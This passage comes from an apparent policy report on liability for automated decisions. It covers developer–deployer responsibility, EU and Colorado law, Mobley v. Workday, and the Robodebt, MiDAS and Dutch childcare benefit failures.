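There is little direct evidence on how liability affects automated decisions, and much of the best research concerns medicine. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five American states that limited damages for medical malpractice between 2003 and 2005. Preventable harm to hospital patients generally became more frequent afterwards, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had made hospitals safer.

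Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied military hospitals, where American soldiers on active duty cannot sue over their treatment but their relatives can. Hospitals spent about 5 percent less on inpatient care when patients could not sue, and those patients did no worse, so some of what doctors do for fear of lawsuits seems to be wasted. But soldiers and relatives use the same hospitals, so this comparison would miss any precaution that protects everyone, such as a better procedure for checking drugs. Correcting a benefits program also protects everyone in it, so the study of the five states is the closer comparison.

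Liability can also lead companies to abandon useful products. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that after lawsuits over jaw implants in the late 1980s and early 1990s, large suppliers of the plastics involved stopped selling them to makers of permanent implants, and patents for new implants fell sharply. A lender facing heavy damages for wrongful refusals might likewise stop offering loans to people whose records are hard to assess, leaving them no better off than if it had refused them.

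One person's successful lawsuit may do little to change a company's practices. Years before the Ramirez verdict, Sandra Cortez sued TransUnion over the same kind of false match. In 2007 a jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, but the judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. TransUnion still did not start comparing birth dates, although that would have ruled out many false matches.

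German credit scoring has changed more. The agency in the Bayreuth case told the court that it intended to give people similar information about their scores in future. In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score meant to be easier for consumers to understand, according to dpa-AFX. Damages of €1,000 or €3,000 can hardly explain these changes by themselves. The CJEU had already ruled against SCHUFA's position in 2023, many people were suing for information, and parliament was preparing a law on scoring. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 20 November 2026 and requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations even to people who have suffered no loss.

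## How should responsibility be divided between developers and deployers?

Developers and deployers control different causes of error. The benefits agency in the damages example could halve its wrong refusals by correcting its own data, but many deployers cannot fix their errors this way because the fault is in another company's software, which they can neither inspect nor change.

| Who controls it | What they control | How it can lead to a wrong decision |
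|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data | Past hiring decisions in the data favoured men |
| Developer | Model | The program counts wages from a job that has ended |
| Developer | Testing | Nobody compared error rates between ethnic groups |
| Developer | Documentation | The manual omits that the program misreads self-employed people's income |
| Deployer | Purpose | An employer uses a scheduling tool to choose whom to dismiss |
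| Deployer | Threshold | A bank sets its cut-off too high |
| Deployer | Local data | The agency's income records are six months old |
| Deployer | Staffing | Clerks have two minutes per file |
| Deployer | Appeals | Nobody reads the letters |

In practice, the roles of developer and deployer can overlap. A developer may supply a default cut-off that a small employer never changes, and a large bank may have the model trained on its own customers' data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the software to the setting where the harm occurs.

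### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In the economics of accident law, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the principle from Steven Shavell's 1987 work and applies it to the companies behind an AI system.

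Suppose ten agencies use the same benefits software, and a fault in it causes €4 million of harm to each agency's claimants. The developer could repair the fault for €3 million, which would halve the harm at all ten agencies. Alternatively, each agency could spend €1 million to build a check around the software, which would halve the harm to its own claimants.

| | Cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
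| The developer repairs the software | €3 million | €20 million |
| Ten agencies each build a check | €10 million | €20 million |

Either a repair by the developer or checks by the agencies would be better than doing nothing, but the repair would cost €7 million less. Adding checks after the repair would bring no further benefit, because each agency would have €2 million of harm left, and a check that halved this would cost as much as it saved.

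Now suppose the software works properly, but one agency has set too strict a cut-off, which causes €2 million of harm to its claimants. The agency could test other cut-offs on its old cases for €100,000. To find the mistake, the developer would have to study the claimants and rules of all ten customers. If that cost €3 million, the developer would spend more than the harm it prevented, so the agency should do the testing.

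Placing liability on the right company also means that fewer victims have to sue. As in the damages example, an agency that cared only about money would spend the €1 million only if at least half of its victims recovered damages. A developer liable to the victims of all ten agencies would make the repair once 15 percent of those victims recovered damages, because 15 percent of €20 million is €3 million, the cost of the repair.

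Developers and deployers both contribute to many mistakes. If software misreads self-employed people's income, for example, both need a reason to prevent harm, the developer by writing a warning and the agency by reading it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any that face no liability will probably invest too little in prevention. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes considering each party's resources as well as its ability to prevent harm, since a developer with no money cannot compensate anyone.

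The principle is harder to apply in court than in an example, because judges would have to estimate what a repair would have cost, and the company that knows the figure has an interest in exaggerating it.

### When contracts solve the problem, and when they don't

If the companies know about a fault and can bargain easily, it may not matter much which of them the law makes liable. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960. Suppose only the agencies are liable. All ten would gain if each paid the developer €300,000 for the repair instead of spending €1 million on its own check. If the developer alone were liable, it could make its customers promise to test their cut-offs, or charge the careless ones more.

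But agencies can't pay to repair a fault they don't know about, and a developer that isn't liable has little reason to tell them. Even if all the agencies knew, each might hold back its €300,000, hoping the other nine would pay.

Standard contract terms can make this worse. Developers often disclaim responsibility for matters such as whether the software suits the customer's purpose, and cap their remaining liability. If a licence capped the developer's liability at a year's fees of €200,000, an agency that paid €4 million in damages could recover at most 5 percent of it from the developer, even if the model caused all the harm. A large bank can negotiate a better contract, but a small employer usually has to accept the standard one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software providers have in some settings made users responsible for managing risks, which undermines risk management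 when the users have no practical control.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. A developer might promise to pay any damages a customer owes because of its software, which would give it a good reason to test the software. But a powerful developer can also demand an indemnity from its customer, so that an employer pays for discrimination by a model it cannot inspect. An indemnity is also limited by what the company giving it can pay. A start-up with €1 million in assets cannot honour a promise to cover €20 million, and it may take too little care because it cannot lose more than it has.

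Even a perfect contract divides only the costs that fall on the two companies. If 5 percent of victims recover damages, the repair saves each of the ten agencies €100,000, or €1 million in total, so they would not pay €3 million for it. The victims would gain far more from the repair, but they take no part in the negotiation.

### Four ways to divide the bill

Because contracts can fail, the legal rule matters. Suppose a claimant has lost €10,000, and a court with all the facts would assign 70 percent of the fault to the developer and 30 percent to the deployer. The table shows the most she could recover.

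| Who is liable | Both can pay | Developer bankrupt | Deployer bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer | €10,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Only the developer | €10,000 | €0 | €10,000 |
| Both, each for the whole loss | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Each for its share of the fault | €10,000 | €3,000 | €7,000 |

Making only the deployer liable is simple for the claimant, who knows who refused her. But if the deployer is liable only for its own carelessness, and not for the software's mistakes, it can blame the software and she gets nothing. The rule also wastes money when the fault is in the software, because ten agencies may each build their own check. If each check cost €2.5 million, no agency would build one, and a fault well worth repairing would remain.

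If only the developer is liable, the agency that set the reckless cut-off pays nothing. The developer will raise its prices to cover the damages, so careful customers will pay for careless ones unless the developer can tell them apart. The claimant also may not know which company built the program.

Under joint liability, the claimant can recover the whole €10,000 from either company, which can then claim part of it back from the other according to fault. The GDPR has this rule for organisations responsible for damage from the same use of personal data, and the Product Liability Directive has a similar one. The claimant doesn't have to find out whose fault the mistake was. The companies argue about that afterwards, and they have the contract, the test results and the logs.

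The drawback is that a deployer with 5 percent of the fault may have to pay for the whole loss if the developer is bankrupt. Businesses also worry that juries will blame whichever company is richer. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, earlier research by Hans found no support for a simple version of that theory.

Dividing liability by share of fault treats the developer and deployer most fairly, since neither pays for the other. But the claimant bears the risk that one of them is bankrupt, abroad or unknown to her. In court, each will blame the other, and she cannot check either account. If jurors assigned 40 percent of the fault to the software itself, and the law did not make either company pay that share, she would lose €4,000 of a €10,000 claim.

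Joint liability is clearly the best of the four options for someone who cannot tell whether the developer or the deployer was at fault. It also gives both companies a reason to be careful, provided that whichever one compensates the person can recover the other's share. A licence that caps what the developer owes its customers can block the deployer's claim, and joint liability then affects the companies in much the same way as making only the deployer liable.

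### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act normally makes the developer responsible for the design and testing of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the developer's duties in three situations, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, as a bank would by selling a supplier's credit score under its own brand.
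- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. An employer might do this by retraining a hiring program on its own staff appraisals.
- It changes the purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk. An agency that sets up an ordinary chatbot to decide benefit claims would be an example.

If the developer expected customers to choose their own cut-off, a badly chosen one would usually fit none of these. The agency would remain a deployer, with lighter duties, even though its choice caused the harm.

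When a deployer takes over as provider, the original developer no longer counts as the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access. But Article 25, as adopted in 2024, exempts a developer from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exemption makes sense if the developer could not have tested for the new use, but it also means that the agency with the chatbot has all the duties of a developer and no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

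Article 25 does not determine who pays damages. At most, a claimant could use a breach of the duties it assigns as evidence of fault or, in Italy, to make the company disprove causation. Most of those duties are postponed until December 2027.

### Colorado's rules on documents, fault and indemnities

The statute that the Colorado General Assembly passed in May 2026 deals with liability directly, though only for discrimination. From 1 January 2027, developers must give deployers documents describing the software's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and how to monitor the software and review its output. Developers must also report significant updates within a reasonable time and keep records for three years.

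The statute doesn't expressly require disclosure of error rates or test results. An employer could therefore learn that a program is unsuitable for senior posts without learning how often it rejects qualified people for junior ones. The Colorado act that this statute replaced would also have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Krieg DeVault notes that the legislature dropped that duty.

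If a decision influenced by such software breaks Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. The act creates no joint liability beyond what existing law permits, and since 1986 Colorado has generally made each defendant in an injury case pay only for its own share of the fault. A rejected applicant who lost $50,000 and sued only the employer might therefore recover $20,000 if the developer had 60 percent of the fault. She can sue both companies, and the employer must normally give her the developer's name if she asks.

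A developer is liable under these provisions only if the customer used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. An employer that uses a scheduling tool to choose whom to dismiss, for example, would probably be solely liable.

The act also voids some indemnities. Neither a developer nor an employer can use a contract to make the other cover damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination. The exception is a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the software in an unintended way. Both companies may still buy insurance.

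This is a sensible way to keep the cost with the company that could have prevented the discrimination. But it does not change other contract terms or cover random mistakes. If a program misreads employment dates for applicants of every race, sex and age, the licence can still require the employer to pay the whole cost.

Legal 500 describes the federal court order pausing enforcement of the act as a restraint on the attorney general, so the order should not stop applicants from bringing their own discrimination suits.

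### Mobley v. Workday

Federal anti-discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies and has no special rules for software developers. Its definition of "employer" includes any agent of an employer. Derek Mobley relied on this when he sued Workday in February 2023 without suing any of the employers that had rejected him. Workday replied that the law does not cover software vendors.

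In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function such as hiring to it. She let the case proceed that July because Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation. According to his complaint, Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others, and he once received a rejection less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. Lin saw no legal difference between delegating the task to a person and delegating it to a program. But she rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers.

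At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it without telling customers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not covered either, nobody would be liable. The example is extreme, but it shows why making only the deployer liable can fail when only the developer knows about the fault.

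Not every supplier is an agent. In Lin's example, an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over forty has made the decision itself. *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang's essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposes judging whether a vendor is an agent by how much its software influences the decision. A vendor would be an agent if recruiters were free to reject its software's recommendations but almost never did. This would stop vendors from escaping liability by adding a nominal reviewer. Workday already relies on the human role in its defence. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said the company's tools have human oversight at their core.

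The argument that Workday is the employers' agent is weak on control. An agent normally works under the control of the party that hired it, but employers cannot see how Workday's models produce their results. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control because they can switch off features, overrule individual results or cancel the contract. But a customer can cancel its contract with almost any supplier, so that power alone does not make a supplier an agent. The power to overrule individual results is better evidence of agency.

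Lin did not find that Workday had discriminated or acted as anyone's agent, and the ruling does not bind other courts. California has gone further with its employment regulations of October 2025, which define an agent as anyone who exercises a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated system.

The case has since grown. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she let even applicants from other states proceed with claims under California law. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

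On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse a class action that could cover millions of applicants and to dissolve the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' sworn statements describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

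That last comparison is weak evidence of discrimination, since most applicants for any job get a rejection or no answer. The argument about configuration is stronger. If the alleged bias comes from Workday's models, one trial can examine it for everyone, and Workday could probably have prevented it most cheaply. If it comes from the settings that each employer chose, the claims differ from employer to employer, and the employers were better placed to prevent it. The plaintiffs will have trouble showing which of these explains any age bias, because the data they obtained contains no ages and their expert did not analyse it.

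The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Lin dissolves the age group, Workday wants the members' claims dismissed in a way that lets them sue individually, Infobae reports, though few would find an individual suit worthwhile.

If the applicants win, Workday will not necessarily bear the cost. Chang points out that Workday negotiates indemnities with its customers, and considers these the proper way to divide the cost. That is persuasive for a large employer with good lawyers, but Colorado's ban is a better answer for a small employer that cannot inspect the model. In *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, the law firm SGR Law also expects disputes over indemnities and later claims against employers. The court has ordered Workday to produce its customer list, which would help applicants find those employers.

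### General-purpose models and AI agents

Mobley's case mostly concerns one vendor and its customers. With many newer hiring tools, the vendor builds on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company developed. If the model rates people with certain names lower, hundreds of vendors and thousands of employers may repeat the bias. The model's developer could probably remove it more cheaply than all of them could, for the same reason that one repair was cheaper than ten local checks.

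But this developer is also the furthest from the applicant. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the law mostly limits liability to harm a company could foresee, and that the boundaries between the companies in such a chain are often unclear. The developer of a credit score knows that banks will use it to refuse loans, but the developer of a language model may not find out that an agency used it to refuse benefits until there is a lawsuit.

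A vendor that adapts a language model seldom becomes legally responsible for the model itself. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the European Commission's guidance, this generally happens when the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. A vendor that used 1 percent of the original computing power to train a model on old job applications would normally not become responsible for it. The vendor would still have a developer's duties for the hiring system it built, and it would depend on the model's developer for information about the model. EU parliamentary officials preparing changes to the AI Act provisionally agreed to extend the Act's cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

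Developers of such models can also limit their liability by prohibiting certain uses. The exemption in Article 25 encourages this, and so does Colorado's rule that developers are liable only for uses they intended or agreed to. A prohibition is fair if the developer enforces it. If the developer knows that thousands of customers use its chatbot to sort applicants and does nothing, the prohibition moves the cost to employers who cannot fix the model. Lawmakers could let developers rely on a prohibition only if they have made a reasonable effort to enforce it.

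AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software, can involve more companies in a decision. Suppose an employer's agent searches for information about an applicant, orders a background check from an outside service, and sends a rejection because the service returned the criminal record of someone with the same name. The service made the first mistake, but the company that built the agent could have made it compare birth dates, the model's developer could have trained the model to notice the mismatch, and the employer could have required a person to confirm any criminal record.

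*Governing AI Agents* warns that if liability depended mainly on blame, the companies could all use the agent's autonomy as an excuse, and a company might benefit from failing to control its agent. A rule based on who could have prevented the harm avoids this, because the employer could have chosen not to let the agent send rejections by itself.

Proof also becomes harder, because the applicant would need the agent's log to learn that it had ordered a background check at all. The model may have changed since then, and if the developer updated it after the employer's tests, those tests may no longer describe how it behaves. If each company is liable only for its share of the fault, the applicant might have to trace all four and prove what each did wrong to recover her whole loss. Joint liability would let her sue the employer, the one company she is sure to know, for the full amount and leave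 it to recover the other three companies' shares from them.

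## What ended the harm in three large public failures?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment-fraud program MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair each harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. People could appeal and go to court in all three places, yet the practices continued for years. Judgments and inquiries show in some detail what each protection achieved.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

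In Australia, the benefit a student or job seeker receives depends on what they earn each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the benefits agency Centrelink compared the earnings people reported with their tax records. The tax records showed only what an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a year. Centrelink's program assumed that the person had earned the same amount in every fortnight of that period.

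Suppose Ruby works full-time in a shop for half a year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight. She then starts a degree, keeps a few hours at the shop for A$200 a fortnight, and receives a student benefit of A$500. Under simplified rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | Earnings before the degree | Earnings during the degree | Benefit due during the degree |
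|---|---|---|---|
| What Ruby earned | A$2,000 | A$200 | A$500 |
| What the program assumed | A$1,100 | A$1,100 | A$100 |

The program calculates that Ruby, who owes nothing, was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. Centrelink often added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$5,720. The average also understates her earnings before the degree, but she claimed no benefit then, so the two mistakes do not cancel out.

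Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, describe a similar real case, that of their client Deanna Amato. She had switched from full-time to casual work for the same employer when she began studying. Averaging her income overstated her earnings almost fourfold in the six fortnights when she received a benefit. Centrelink demanded A$3,215.38. It sent letters to an address she had left years before, and she learned of the debt only when Centrelink took her tax refund of more than A$1,700. Her payslips later showed that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$1.48, and a further calculation showed an underpayment of about A$480.

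In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved the first settlement and found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been paid incorrectly, and the government argued that some did owe money, but an average of their income could not show which ones.

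Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for details, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). Robodebt dropped this step and left people to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of potential debts Centrelink could pursue rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

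This is good evidence for human oversight by staff who can obtain missing information. The old compliance officers could get the fortnightly figures that the tax records lacked, and Centrelink found Amato's A$1.48 by getting those figures after she had sued. Formal reviewers of Robodebt decisions were much less useful. Only 1.1 percent of debts received a formal internal review, and a reviewer who has to apply an unlawful rule will confirm the debt it produces. Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that many review officers simply used the average again.

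### Why hundreds of tribunal losses did not stop Robodebt

People could also appeal to an independent tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it, in the circumstances of the case, in about 114. It therefore questioned the method in about four out of five of these decisions. The 431 decisions amount to roughly one for every thousand people who received an unlawful demand.

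Each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not legally prove a debt. He had invited the department responsible for Centrelink to the hearing, but it sent only written submissions, which did not address whether averaging was lawful. The department did not appeal to the second tier, which usually publishes its decisions, or mention his ruling in later cases. In May 2018 it received internal advice not to challenge another loss because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

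Losing these appeals did not force the department to stop. It cancelled a few hundred debts and kept collecting the rest. The next person to appeal had to make the same argument from the beginning, without knowing that others had won with it. The department defended its position by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging.

Scrutiny of the scheme as a whole failed too. In December 2014, before Robodebt began, government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet ministers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the proposal. Another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent official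 who investigates complaints about government. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it continued for another two and a half years. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

This is a problem for Green's proposal that agencies justify a system in writing before they use it. A written justification helps only if it is honest or outsiders can check it. But Robodebt might have failed the public stage of Green's proposal, since any casual worker who read a plain description of averaging could have spotted the flaw.

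### What the Amato case changed

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, who had studied and worked part-time, went to the Federal Court to challenge Centrelink's demand for A$3,725. Within a week, Centrelink reduced the demand to A$602.87. It then accepted the income she had originally reported, cancelled the debt, and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit accuse UnitedHealth of a similar tactic.

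Her lawyers filed a second case in June, for Amato. Centrelink dropped Amato's debt as well, but this case was due for a final hearing in December. Two weeks before the hearing, Centrelink told its staff to stop raising debts from averages alone. On 27 November the government agreed to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid, because no evidence supported the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

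The declaration formally concerned one woman's debt, but the same reasoning applied to everyone whose debt was based only on an average. It was also public, unlike the tribunal decisions.

The government also faced other pressures. The Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, had advised in September that aspects of averaging broke the law. A Senate inquiry was hearing evidence, and the law firm Gordon Legal had announced a class action, which it filed on 19 November. Nobody can fully separate these causes. But the government had withstood public criticism and tribunal losses for almost three years, and it gave way when a court was about to rule in public. The test case is therefore the most likely reason it stopped in November 2019, nine months after Masterton's first filing and more than four years after the scheme started.

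### What the class action and the Royal Commission added

In February 2020 the government admitted in the class action that averages alone could not justify a debt, but denied that it had to pay the money back. Three months later it announced refunds. It had returned A$707.9 million by the time Murphy considered the settlement in 2021, so the A$112 million it agreed to pay was mostly a substitute for interest. After the main legal costs, this payment came to about A$260 each for 394,000 people.

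Murphy approved the sum partly because he thought the remaining claims were weak. In his view, ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but there was little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration" and thought it was more likely a blunder than a conspiracy.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, then found much of what had been missing and reported in July 2023. Gordon Legal used the new evidence to appeal against the settlement it had negotiated, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Beach (2026) approved the new settlement in June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, and let the claimants add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed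 their powers. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative's death connected with a Robodebt demand.

The extra money depended on evidence from internal documents. Without the Royal Commission's power to obtain them, the case would have ended with the A$112 million.

But the money is late, and many people will not get any. About 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 affected people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, those who registered would receive an average of roughly A$3,500 each. Registration closed in May 2026, and any money left at the end goes back to the government. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and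 March 2027, but people who want their losses assessed individually will have to wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It wanted agencies to let independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions, and asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-tier decisions. The law that set up the new tribunal requires this, and also requires its president to report systemic faults to ministers. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal, believes these measures would have forced the government to deal with Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible, although a department could still cancel each contested debt before the tribunal ruled on it, as Centrelink did with Masterton's.

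### MiDAS: fraud findings without evidence of intent

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect unemployment benefit fraud. The program compared claimants' statements with employers' records and, when they differed, sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, the program recorded a finding of fraud.

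It made two basic errors. Like Robodebt, it could spread wages from an employer evenly over a whole period when the person had worked for only part of it. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and lost the job in February could appear to have been working in March. It also treated a discrepancy, or a failure to answer its questionnaire, as proof of intent to deceive. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using once they found work.

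People had to repay the disputed benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a person who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000. The agency collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed these findings itself. An early check of 22,427 fully automated cases found that 93 percent were not fraud. The full review, which the agency finished in August 2017, allows a rough comparison between cases with and without human involvement.

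| Fraud findings | Number | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, about 44,000 findings were wrong. The cases involving staff had a much lower error rate, which may mean that people stopped some false accusations. But staff may also have received different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't show what share of false accusations they stopped. Even with a person involved, the agency wrongly accused people of fraud in more than four cases out of ten, which is hard to call a working safeguard.

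Individual appeals were a poor remedy, because claimants had 30 days to respond to a notice that might be sitting in the same unused account, and a successful appeal cancelled only that person's penalty. In April 2015 several claimants and a trade union sued the agency in federal court, and in August it stopped letting the program make fraud findings alone. As in Australia, the agency made the change while facing a lawsuit against the whole practice, although press coverage was growing too. It settled the suit in early 2017 and had refunded about $21 million by August of that year.

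Compensation beyond the refunds depended on a second lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which three claimants filed in September 2015. For years the courts dealt mainly with whether anyone could sue. The state first argued that the claimants had missed a six-month deadline. The Michigan Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2019. The state then argued that people could not claim money for a breach of their rights under Michigan's constitution.

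The claimants also won on that point in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* describes the ruling as allowing such claims against the state in most circumstances. The ACLU had argued for this result, so it is not neutral, but the ruling clearly helps future victims of state agencies in Michigan. Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after the claimants sued and more than seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

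### The Dutch affair: officials and judges took part

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of parents' childcare costs. The tax office pays it in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. For years, officials reclaimed the entire benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their own share in full.

Suppose childcare cost a mother €14,000 a year, of which the benefit covered €12,000, and she could document only €1,700 of her €2,000 share. If the tax office had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs she couldn't document, she would have owed about €260. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed the full €12,000. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents whom they suspected of fraud because the parents had used the same childcare agency.

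From 2013, a self-learning program scored applications for risk, and the tax office sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020. The officials saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they could not tell that nationality had contributed.

The program chose whom to check, but an official made the decision that ruined the family. Even an official who examined every receipt carefully would have demanded the €12,000, because the tax office understood the law to require it. The program made the harm fall more heavily on some groups, but the all-or-nothing rule came from people. The affair is therefore weaker evidence about automation than the other two cases, but stronger evidence that an official's involvement does not by itself protect anyone.

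Dutch parents mostly lost their appeals, whereas in Australia many people won and the department ignored the results. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, held that the law gave the tax office no choice but to reclaim the full amount. Each defeat made the next appeal look more hopeless. A right to contest a decision gives people little protection when the judge applies the same harsh rule as the official.

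In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of a group of parents and called for compensation. Over the next two years, journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking for documents. In October 2019 the Council of State changed its reading of the law and allowed proportionate demands. When a parliamentary committee reported in December 2020, its chair said that since the benefit began, ministers and top officials had had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm (Van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*). According to a summary by the tax publisher Nextens, the committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned in January 2021.

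Most parents did not have to sue for compensation. The government offered a flat €30,000 to anyone it recognised as a victim, and more to those who had lost more. Parents did not have to prove what each wrong demand had cost them, a requirement that defeats many ordinary damages claims. Officials still had to decide who qualified. More than 69,000 people applied, and according to a parliamentary paper from the Staten-Generaal, the assessments took until the end of 2025.

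About 60 percent of the recognised parents received exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400, according to government answers in Eerste Kamer (2026). These payments had passed €1.7 billion in total by the end of 2025, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. Some are still claiming for further losses. Nearly 14,000 applicants have objected to a refusal, and by March 2026 officials had recognised 92 people as victims after first refusing them.

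The flat sum has made compensation faster but less precise. It overpays a parent who lost €5,000 and had few other problems, and may be far too little for one who lost a home. But even the parents who waited longest for their assessment got an answer sooner after the government's offer than the *Bauserman* claimants did after filing suit.

### What stopped each practice

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
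|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Treated average income as actual income | Treated discrepancies and silence as fraud | Reclaimed everything over small shortfalls |
| People harmed | About 433,000 | About 44,000 wrong findings | About 42,000 recognised parents |
| Human check | Mostly removed | None in about two thirds of findings | Officials decided |
| Individual appeals | Often won, then ignored | Many missed the deadline | Mostly lost until 2019 |
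| What probably stopped it | A test case close to a ruling | A lawsuit and publicity | A new court ruling after political pressure |
| Years before it stopped | More than 4 | About 2 | About 14 |
| Compensation beyond refunds | A$587 million | $20 million | More than €1.7 billion, including repayments |

Each practice ended when somebody challenged the rule itself, in court or in public, and so threatened every decision made under it. Compensation came later, so it cannot have ended the practices. The prospect of paying it may have helped in Australia, where the class action and the halt came within days of each other. But the prospect of lawsuits had not stopped any of the three schemes from starting. The officials who designed them did not expect to pay, and taxpayers eventually paid instead.

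These three cases are also a biased sample, since people know about them only because they went so badly wrong. No royal commission investigates when a clerk notices a faulty rule in its first week, or when an agency loses one appeal and repairs its program. The cases therefore cannot show how often reviewers or appeals succeed, or which succeeds more often.

All three organisations were also public bodies. They had to follow published laws and answer to parliaments and courts, and they could not go bankrupt. A private lender with a bad scoring model faces no royal commission, and the applicants it rejects may have no legal right to a loan that they could enforce through a test case. But a company cannot seize tax refunds, and its customers can sometimes leave.

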